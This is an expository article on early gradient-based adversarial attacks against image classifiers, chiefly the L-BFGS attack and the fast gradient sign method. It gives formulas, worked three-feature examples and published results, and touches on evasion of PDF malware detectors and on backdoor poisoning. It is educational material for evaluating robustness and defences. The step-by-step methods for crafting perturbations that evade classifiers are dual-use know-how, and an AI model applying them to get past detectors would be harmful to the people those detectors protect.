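# Early gradient-based attacks on neural networks and their use as baselines

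## What an attack needs to know and what it tries to do

A gradient-based attack on a neural network uses the derivatives of the network's loss function to make the network fail. Engineers use such derivatives in training to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker uses derivatives to increase the loss, either by altering an input until the network mislabels it or by corrupting the network's training data.

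Attacks on machine learning predate these methods. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past a linear filter. Work on deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that hardly perceptible changes to a picture altered the label a network gave it. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient method the same year, while working on computer security and how to evade malware detectors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then reduced the search for such changes to a single step. Stronger attacks have since replaced these early ones in serious security tests, and researchers now use the early ones mainly as baselines for measuring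 newer attacks and defences.

### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one of k labels. For a greyscale image the numbers are pixel intensities, so a 28-by-28 picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The network's last layer produces k raw scores, one for each label, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

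softmax(z)_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

These serve as probabilities, and the label with the largest one is the prediction, f(x).

A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the network's output for input x fits a given label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. It is close to zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. An attacker needs the loss because the predicted label stays constant over whole regions of input space and then changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. The loss changes gradually, so its gradient shows which small changes to the input increase it.

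Backpropagation computes that derivative by applying the chain rule from the output backwards, one layer at a time. At each layer it computes the derivative with respect to the layer's weights, which is used for training, and the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs, which is used to continue to the layer before. Ordinary training can stop at the first hidden layer because it doesn't change the data. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, points out that one further step, from the first hidden layer to the input, gives a gradient that standard training never uses. This input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to x, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

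A classifier with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Let each feature lie between 0 and 1, let the weights be w = (2, −3, 1), and let there be no bias term. The score is s = w·x, and the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) gives the probability of the positive class. (A softmax over the two logits s and 0 gives the same number.) The classifier predicts the positive class when s is above zero. For the input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2),

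s = 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9

and σ(0.9) is about 0.711, so the prediction is positive. Suppose that this is correct. The loss is then −log 0.711, or about 0.341, and its two gradients are

- with respect to the weights: (σ(s) − 1)x = −0.289 × (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) ≈ (−0.145, −0.029, −0.058)
- with respect to the input: (σ(s) − 1)w = −0.289 × (2, −3, 1) ≈ (−0.578, 0.867, −0.289)

A training step subtracts a small multiple of the weight gradient from the weights w. An attacker instead moves the input x in a direction that agrees with the input gradient. The second feature has the smallest value of the three, but its entry in the input gradient is the largest because the loss is most sensitive to the feature with the largest weight.

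### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance measure and ε (epsilon) is small. This definition is based on the assumption that a change this small does not alter the input's true class.

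Papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly, and this affects the results. Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack free to pick the easiest wrong label needs no change in 20% of cases. Papers also differ on what "adversarial" means. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call any image that an attack outputs "adversarial", whether or not it fools the network, and use "misclassified adversarial image" for one that does. Under the definition above, only the misclassified images are adversarial.

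Papers on these attacks often measure the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm or its max norm. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The max norm, also written L-infinity, is the largest change to any one coordinate. One perturbation can be larger than another in one norm and smaller in the other. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, gives a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. Szegedy and colleagues also report the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 0.1 for the first change. Neither norm matches human eyesight perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

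Epsilon is the largest perturbation an attack may use, and it means little without a norm and a pixel scale. An 8-bit image stores intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many papers divide these by 255 to work on the scale [0,1]. A max-norm epsilon of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Kurakin and colleagues always use 0 to 255, while Carlini and Wagner use [0,1]. Some networks rescale their inputs again. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues has an epsilon of .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the network under attack, converts its inputs. On the [0,1] scale the smallest bit is 1/255, or about 0.004, so anyone who reads .007 as a [0,1] figure will think the perturbation was nearly twice as large as it was.

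How large a change is acceptable also depends on the data. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allow an epsilon of 0.25, which would be very visible in a photograph. They justify this by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

A targeted attack must make the model output one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, since any successful targeted attack also meets it. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. In the security literature, Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks aimed at particular samples or users, and call the choice of a particular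 wrong label "error-specific".

A white-box attack has full access to the model's weights. A black-box attack does not, so it relies on the model's responses to queries or on adversarial examples made on a substitute model, which may transfer to the target. Many levels of access fall between these two. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at test time, and the ability to send queries. The early gradient attacks are white-box in their basic form because computing the input gradient exactly requires the architecture and the weights.

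Few real attackers have that much access, but researchers assume it because they want to know the worst case and because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness in the white-box setting implies robustness in the black-box setting, but not the reverse. This holds when robustness is judged against the best possible white-box attack. A particular gradient attack can still fail where a black-box attack succeeds if the model's gradients are uninformative, a condition known as gradient masking.

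### Two problems an attacker can pose

The first problem is to find the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote it as

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^m

where r is the perturbation, l is the label the attacker wants and m is the number of pixels. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. A method that tackles this problem is a minimum-norm attack, and the L-BFGS attack is the earliest one for deep networks. It returns a distance for every input, and papers usually report the mean or the median.

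The second problem fixes epsilon in advance and asks for as much damage as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^m

where δ is the perturbation and y is the correct label. (A targeted version lowers the loss on the wanted label instead.) A method of this kind is a fixed-budget attack, and the fast gradient sign method is the simplest example. Papers report its success rate at the chosen epsilon, or else the robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack.

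*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as versions of a single trade-off, in which a more confident misclassification requires a larger perturbation. Solving the untargeted form of the first problem exactly would give the robust accuracy at every epsilon in the same norm, because a model is vulnerable at a given epsilon on exactly those inputs whose smallest adversarial perturbation is no larger than epsilon. Plotted against epsilon, robust accuracy starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when epsilon is zero and falls as epsilon grows. The median distance from a minimum-norm attack gives one point on this curve, the epsilon at which half the attacks succeed. For deep networks, an exact solution to either problem is usually computationally infeasible, so every practical attack is an approximation.

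A minimum-norm attack stops just across the boundary between two labels, where the model is nearly undecided. A fixed-budget attack may use its whole budget and can produce an example that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations are a good way to study a model's sensitivity, but that security assessments should assume an attacker who can change the input more will do so. This seems right for security, but the smallest distance is still just as useful for comparing two models without a particular attacker in mind.

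In the three-feature classifier, the first problem is to find the shortest move that brings the score from 0.9 down to the boundary at zero. The second is to lower the score as far as possible while moving each feature by at most epsilon. In both problems, all three features must stay between 0 and 1.

### Changing an input and changing the training data

In both problems, the attacker takes a trained model and leaves its weights unchanged. Security researchers call this evasion. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data, which changes the weights the model learns. The model may then get ordinary, unaltered inputs wrong.

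Poisoned data are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, even when an attacker has used gradients to design them. The US standards institute's glossary (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" and places poisoning in the training stage. The abstract of *Wild Patterns* uses the term more loosely, for perturbations at both training and test time, although the paper's table of attacks lists it only under evasion. Backdoor poisoning requires access at both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and shows it to the model again at test time.

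Evasion and poisoning also require different derivatives. An evasion attacker calculates how the loss on one input changes as that input changes. A poisoner has to calculate how a training point alters the weights and how the altered weights change the errors on other inputs, which takes much more computation.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline attack is a well-understood attack that takes little compute to run. A new attack must beat it, and a new defence must at least withstand it. Carlini and Wagner offered their own attacks as baselines, suggesting that designers "at least check" a defence against them before relying on it.

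A new attack must be compared fairly with earlier ones. Cinà and colleagues complain that each new attack outperforms its predecessors in tests that use different models, settings and numbers of passes through the network. They re-ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on a common set of models with a cap on the number of passes, and found that only a few consistently did better than the rest. They also found five programming errors, and markedly different results from different implementations of the same attack. An attack that uses a hundred gradients should outperform a single-step attack, which uses one, so that result alone doesn't show that the new method uses its gradients well.

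A new defence that survives a baseline attack meets only a minimal requirement. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attacks that are not adapted to the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and say that an evaluation should never use the fast gradient sign method as its only attack.

An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a model still classifies 4,000 of 10,000 test images correctly after an attack at a given epsilon. Its robust accuracy at that epsilon is at most 40%, because it misclassifies the other 6,000. For the remaining 4,000, the experiment shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not find an adversarial example. A better attack might find one for every image. Measured distances are also upper bounds, because the perturbation an attack finds may be longer than the shortest one that exists. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized benchmark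 of defended models, explains that poorly chosen attacks or settings make models appear more robust than they are.

A defence can seem much more robust against existing attacks than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within epsilon changes the label. According to NIST, limited scalability and heavy computing requirements still held back such formal verification in 2025.

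## The L-BFGS attack, a search for the smallest change

### Two groups with different aims

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector was nonlinear, and they guessed that the nonlinearity gave protection. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if an attack were designed for nonlinear classifiers. The gradient was the obvious tool because it gives the direction in which a classifier's output changes fastest, however complicated the classifier is.

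Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, put this into practice, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They attacked neural networks and support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Their classifiers compute a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker solves

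minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original malicious input and d is a distance. This is a fixed-budget attack. They rejected the idea of stopping just across the boundary, because a defender could block such inputs by slightly moving the decision threshold. The algorithm takes a step of fixed length against the gradient, projects the result back if it has gone beyond d_max, and stops when the score no longer falls appreciably. An optional "mimicry" term pulls the input towards known legitimate examples, so that the search doesn't drift into regions where the classifier had no training data and its score means little.

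In the PDF experiments, the features were counts of keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might corrupt the file. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files, five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Evading one with a curved boundary took somewhat more. Neural networks with one hidden layer looked much more robust because their gradient was close to zero over large regions, an early case of gradient masking. The descent stalled after a few steps, and the mimicry term got it moving again.

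The same paper shows a handwritten 3 that a classifier classifies as a 7. Biggio and Roli later called the paper's digit examples the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper states that the digit classifier was a linear support vector machine and reports nonlinear results only for PDF files.

Szegedy and colleagues had no attacker in mind when they posted their paper that December. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

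Biggio and colleagues were therefore the first to use gradient-based evasion against nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and the attacks on linear spam filters are even older. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show the effect in deep networks for image recognition, and they introduced the term "adversarial examples".

### From a constraint to a penalty

The condition f(x + r) = l, that the perturbed picture gets the wanted label, has no useful gradient for an optimizer to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

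minimize c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]^m

L is the loss measured against the wanted label, so it falls as the network gives l more probability. The constant c is the price of distance. Minimizing this sum for one value of c doesn't guarantee that the network outputs l, so the attack has an outer loop:

1. Choose a wrong label l and a value of c.
2. Starting from the original picture, minimize the sum with L-BFGS, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
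3. Check whether the network now labels the picture l.
4. If it does, save r and raise c, which makes distance more expensive. If it doesn't, lower c.
5. Repeat until the highest c that works and the lowest c that fails are close together, then return the shortest r that worked.

Szegedy and colleagues describe this search in a single sentence, without implementation details. Tabacof and Valle give a fuller procedure in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). They start with a constant too weak to change the label, double it until the attack succeeds, and then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds. During the halving, each run starts from an earlier solution, which saves time. They also pick the wrong label at random, since trying all 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would take too much computation.

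### What L-BFGS stores

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four people who devised the underlying method. Plain gradient descent uses only a function's slope, so someone has to choose the step size. Newton's method also uses the curvature and jumps to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation of the function. The curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which has m² entries for a picture with m pixel values. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) calculate in *LP-BFGS ATTACK* that the Hessian would fill 144 gigabytes for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

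A quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature from gradients alone. After each step it records two vectors, the change in position s and the change in the gradient y. A large y after a short s means the function curves sharply in that direction. The BFGS method combines these pairs into a full matrix B that satisfies Bs = y for the latest step. L-BFGS never builds the matrix and keeps only the last few pairs. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which would take about 24 megabytes for the same colour picture.

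*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes how L-BFGS turns the pairs into a search direction. The algorithm first sets q to the current gradient. It goes through the pairs from newest to oldest, computing α = (s·q)/(s·y) for each and subtracting αy from q. It then multiplies q by a simple starting estimate of the inverse curvature, often a single number. Finally, it goes through the pairs from oldest to newest, computing β = (y·q)/(s·y) for each and adding (α − β)s to q. The result approximates the inverse Hessian times the gradient, and the optimizer moves in the opposite direction.

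After choosing a search direction, the optimizer must choose a step length. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version that tries a length of 1 first. It accepts a step only if the function has fallen enough and the slope along the search direction has flattened enough. Each trial requires another forward and backward pass through the network to compute the loss and gradient at the new point.

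The attack is slow because its passes run inside three nested loops: over values of c, over iterations, and over trial steps. Tabacof and Valle allowed 150 iterations for each value of their constant. At that limit, 20 values would take 3,000 gradients for one picture, not counting rejected steps. The attack is still practical because it adjusts only pixel values. Tabacof and Valle had 784 of them for MNIST and 146,523 for their ImageNet network, whereas training a large network means adjusting hundreds of millions of weights.

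### Which way to move the constant

In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, c multiplies the distance, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still changes the label. They write that they look for the "minimum c" instead, which is backwards. A very small c barely penalizes distance, so the optimizer moves far into the region of the target label and returns a large perturbation.

A short argument confirms this. Let c₁ be smaller than c₂, and let the exact solutions for these two constants have distances D₁ and D₂ and losses L₁ and L₂. Each solution is the best one for its own constant, so

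c₁D₁ + L₁ ≤ c₁D₂ + L₂ and c₂D₂ + L₂ ≤ c₂D₁ + L₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives (c₂ − c₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≤ 0. Since c₂ is larger than c₁, D₂ can't be larger than D₁, so raising c never lengthens the exact solution.

Carlini and Wagner put the constant in front of the loss in their own attack, where the smallest constant that works is the right choice. Tabacof and Valle also look for the smallest value, and their constant behaves like a weight on the loss, because setting it to zero leaves the picture unchanged. Weighting the distance by c is equivalent to weighting the loss by 1/c, since dividing the whole sum by c turns the first form into the second.

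Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeat the slip in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. They put c on the distance but tell the reader to try increasingly large values of c until the attack succeeds. If the first value fails, each increase makes success less likely. Both conventions are still in use. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) puts the constant on the distance, in an untargeted version that subtracts the loss on the correct label. It is therefore worth checking which term the constant multiplies before copying a search procedure from a paper.

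### The three-feature classifier, solved

The small classifier from the previous section has weights w = (2, −3, 1) and gives the input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) a score of s = 0.9. For a linear classifier there is an exact formula for the smallest L2 change, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as the starting point of their own attack:

r = −(s / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖² = 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so r = −(0.9/14) × (2, −3, 1) ≈ (−0.129, 0.193, −0.064). Its length is 0.9/√14, about 0.24. The new input is (0.371, 0.293, 0.136), which lies inside the box. Its score is zero, so an attacker has to go slightly further to cross the boundary.

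The penalty method should find the same answer. It is easier to follow with the squared distance, which Carlini and Wagner also use when they restate the attack, because the squared distance has a well-defined gradient at r = 0 and the plain distance doesn't. The loss on the negative class is log(1 + exp(s′)), where s′ is the score after the change, so the problem is to minimize

c‖r‖² + log(1 + exp(s′)), with s′ = 0.9 + w·r

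Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = −(σ(s′) / 2c) w

Every solution therefore points in the same direction as the shortest change, and c controls only the length. The score s′ appears on both sides of the equation, so it must be solved numerically over a few rounds. The search starts with c = 10, which fails, and c = 1, which works, then halves the interval each time, as follows.

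| c | Score after the change | Length of the change | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.115 | no |
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.506 | yes |
| 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.187 | no |
| 3.25 | −0.11 | 0.271 | yes |
| 4.375 | 0.07 | 0.221 | no |
| 3.8125 | −0.01 | 0.244 | yes |

With c = 1 the attack succeeds, but the change has length about 0.51, more than twice what is necessary. The exact threshold follows from setting s′ = 0, which gives σ(s′) = 1/2 and r = −w/(4c). This equals the shortest change when 1/(4c) = 0.9/14, or c ≈ 3.89. Taking "minimum c" literally would mean lowering c below 1, which makes the perturbation ever longer. Below about c = 0.33, the third feature would become negative if the box constraint didn't hold it at zero.

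The threshold applies only to the formula it was computed from. If the constant multiplied the loss instead, the threshold would be 1/3.89, or about 0.26, and the attacker would want the smallest constant that works. If the formula used the plain distance instead of the squared distance, the threshold would be √14/2, or about 1.87. All three versions produce the same perturbation.

### What the attack found in 2013

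Szegedy and colleagues report finding a close adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, they measured the distortion needed to reduce training accuracy to 0%. They calculated distortion as the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, with pixel values on a [0,1] scale, so multiplying by 28 gives the ordinary L2 norm.

| MNIST model | Test error | Average distortion | L2 norm |
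|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear softmax, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear softmax, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

(Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small. The autoencoder is a network that first learned to reconstruct its inputs.)

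The most resistant model misclassifies a fifth of ordinary test digits, so its robustness came with a large loss of accuracy. More surprisingly, the linear model with weak weight decay is about as easy to attack as the networks with hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as "pockets" that arise because deep networks are so nonlinear. Their table fits that explanation poorly, since a model with no hidden layer has no such pockets.

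Photographs needed much less distortion. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled altered photographs of quite different things as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose the printed examples at random. Rounding starts to matter at this size, because the optimizer returns fractional pixel values and an image file stores whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner point out that rounding slightly weakens an attack with changes this small, and that most earlier work ignored it.

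Random noise of the same size causes almost no errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the distortion that made the two-hidden-layer networks misclassify every digit, caused no errors in either network. At 0.3, their error rates were 5% and 4.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of about 2.8, but it is spread over all directions and moves the picture by only about 0.1 along any particular one. The adversarial perturbation is only about 1.6 long, but its entire length lies in a direction that changes the label. A network can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still have adversarial examples very close to its inputs.

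Szegedy and colleagues also speculated that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet close to every point, like the rational numbers. If so, a little noise should return an adversarial picture to its correct label. Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding noise to 125 adversarial pictures for each of three classifiers. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original distortion to leave the adversarial region completely. The adversarial regions therefore have some volume, although they were less stable than the regions around the original pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that some of their examples fooled other networks, which would be odd if the examples were isolated points.

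### Why the result is not a true minimum

A function is convex if it has no separate valleys, so that moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. The three-feature problem is convex, and the penalty method solves it exactly. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its input, so L-BFGS starts at the original picture and stops at the bottom of whichever valley it enters, even if a shorter perturbation lies in another one. Running more iterations from there doesn't help.

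Tabacof and Valle observe that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model. The inputs that keep the correct label form a convex region with flat boundaries, and the attacker wants the nearest point outside it, which could be across any of those boundaries. With a linear model, the attacker can measure the distance to each boundary and choose the shortest. A deep network has curved boundaries, and the attacker has no list of them to check.

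The search over c adds its own error because, in a non-convex problem, there may be no value of c for which the penalized solution is the shortest adversarial perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared their rule, which uses the smallest constant on the loss that works, with the best constant they could find. The rule's result was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. This is good enough for most purposes, but it means two careful implementations can report different distances for the same picture.

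The choice of loss also affects how small a change the search finds. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a loss based on probabilities can be about half a million times smaller at the original picture than at the nearest adversarial example. A constant that gets the search started therefore gives the loss far too much weight later on, and the optimizer overshoots without regard to distance. In their MNIST tests with random target labels, cross-entropy gave an average L2 distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for a loss based on the logits. They used a different optimizer, but the argument applies equally to L-BFGS.

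A comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggests how large the total error might be. They ran the L-BFGS attack and their own DeepFool on four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The L-BFGS perturbations were about 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's. Part of the gap may be because DeepFool is untargeted, but shorter perturbations clearly existed.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the error by comparing the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack, a stronger relative of the L-BFGS attack, with proven minimums. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a program to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. In the max norm, the proof finished for 38 of 90 cases, and in those the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than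 the attack's result. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. When they nudged the starting point towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it, whereas random nudges made little difference. The error evidently came from the starting point, not from a fault in the optimizer.

These figures come from small networks, and nobody can run the same check on a large one. The L-BFGS attack's upper bound may be loose by a third or more.

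### Whether anyone still uses it

Later attacks kept the penalty but mostly used a different optimizer. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was by far the fastest. They also wrote each pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimized over v, which can take any value. This keeps the pixel between 0 and 1, so the attack no longer needs an optimizer that supports box constraints. The original L-BFGS attack also failed on defensively distilled networks.

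Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had "gradually shelved" attacks based on the Hessian or approximations to it, because of the computation and memory they require. Their attack can use the full BFGS matrix because it changes only a limited number of pixels, which keeps the matrix small.

Recent papers still describe the L-BFGS attack. The 2024 work on a geometric framework lists it first in its appendix of attacks. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives box-constrained L-BFGS as the standard example of an optimization-based attack and adds that such attacks transfer poorly between models. These descriptions are evidence that the attack remains part of the field's background, but much weaker evidence that anyone relies on it to test new defences.

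The L-BFGS optimizer remains more useful than the attack. The 2026 lecture notes report that it can beat simpler methods in training networks to solve physics equations, often after a first phase with Adam, although it is more likely to get stuck at saddle points.

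## The fast gradient sign method, one step of fixed size

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient per picture, while the L-BFGS attack can take thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM a year after the L-BFGS attack because they wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use during training. They also offered its success as evidence for a theory of why adversarial examples exist, though the theory has held up less well than the method.

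### Why the step uses only signs

Let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible. A max-norm limit lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other coordinates do. The attacker can therefore maximize each term of the sum separately, by choosing ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The whole step is

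δ = ε sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as the most important pixel, because under the max norm its movement takes nothing away from the others. Only a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is.

An L2 limit constrains the combined size of all the pixel changes, and the approximate loss rises most when each pixel changes in proportion to its component of the gradient. The step is then δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₂.

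For logistic regression, FGSM is exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the score be s = w·x + b, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−ys)). This loss rises whenever ys falls, and s is linear in x, so the change that lowers ys the most also raises the true loss the most. The sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁. The step therefore moves the score by ε‖w‖₁ towards the wrong class, and the worst-case loss is

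log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − ys))

Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies ‖w‖₁ by y. This is correct for the positive class, but for the negative class it would make the attack lower the loss.

### Untargeted, targeted and L2 versions

The main versions differ by a line or so:

```
g  = gradient of L(x, y) with respect to x     # y is the correct label
x' = x + ε · sign(g)                           # untargeted, max norm
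x' = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂                          # untargeted, L2 norm

h  = gradient of L(x, t) with respect to x     # t is the wanted wrong label
x' = x − ε · sign(h)                           # targeted, max norm

x' = clip(x', 0, 1)                            # ends every version
```

The targeted version subtracts the step to lower the loss on the target label. Kurakin and colleagues use either a random label as the target or the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They also describe an untargeted version that uses the network's own prediction in place of the correct label. When the prediction is correct, this gives the same step as using the correct label.

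Goodfellow and colleagues' formula doesn't include clipping, so its result may not be a valid image. With clipping, the method is still exact for logistic regression, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the right direction. Clipping does shrink the step on MNIST, where most pixels are black and can only become brighter. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, give a clipping rule that also keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. A single max-norm step already does this, so the extra condition matters only for attacks that repeat the step.

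The L2 version needs a much larger epsilon for a step of comparable length. On MNIST, an unclipped max-norm step of 0.25 that changes every pixel has an L2 length of 7. That is more than four times the average L2 length the L-BFGS attack needed against a small network.

### The three-feature classifier again

The small classifier with weights w = (2, −3, 1) gives the input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) a score of 0.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is about (−0.578, 0.867, −0.289), and FGSM keeps only the signs, (−1, 1, −1). The L1 norm of the weights is 6, so a step of size ε lowers the score by 6ε.

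| Epsilon | New input | Score | L2 length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | (0.35, 0.25, 0.05) | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.3 | 0.35 |

An epsilon of 0.15 moves the input exactly to the boundary. This matches Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula for the smallest max-norm change to a linear classifier, |s|/‖w‖₁ = 0.9/6. At 0.2 the label changes and the third feature reaches zero. Beyond that, clipping keeps the third feature at zero, and the score falls by 5 for each unit of epsilon instead of 6.

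The FGSM step at 0.2 has an L2 length of 0.35, while the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is 0.24 long. Most of the excess comes from going past the boundary, since the FGSM step that stops on it is only 8% longer than the minimum. In the max norm, FGSM needs the smaller change to reach the boundary. It moves no feature by more than 0.15, while the smallest L2 change moves the second feature by 0.193.

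The example also shows that the linear approximation can misjudge the loss and still give the best direction, because the loss always rises as the score falls. At an epsilon of 0.2, the approximation predicts a loss of 0.69, but the true loss is 0.85. In a network with hidden layers, the direction is not guaranteed to be the best one.

### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of model. The MNIST rows below use pixel values between 0 and 1.

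| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
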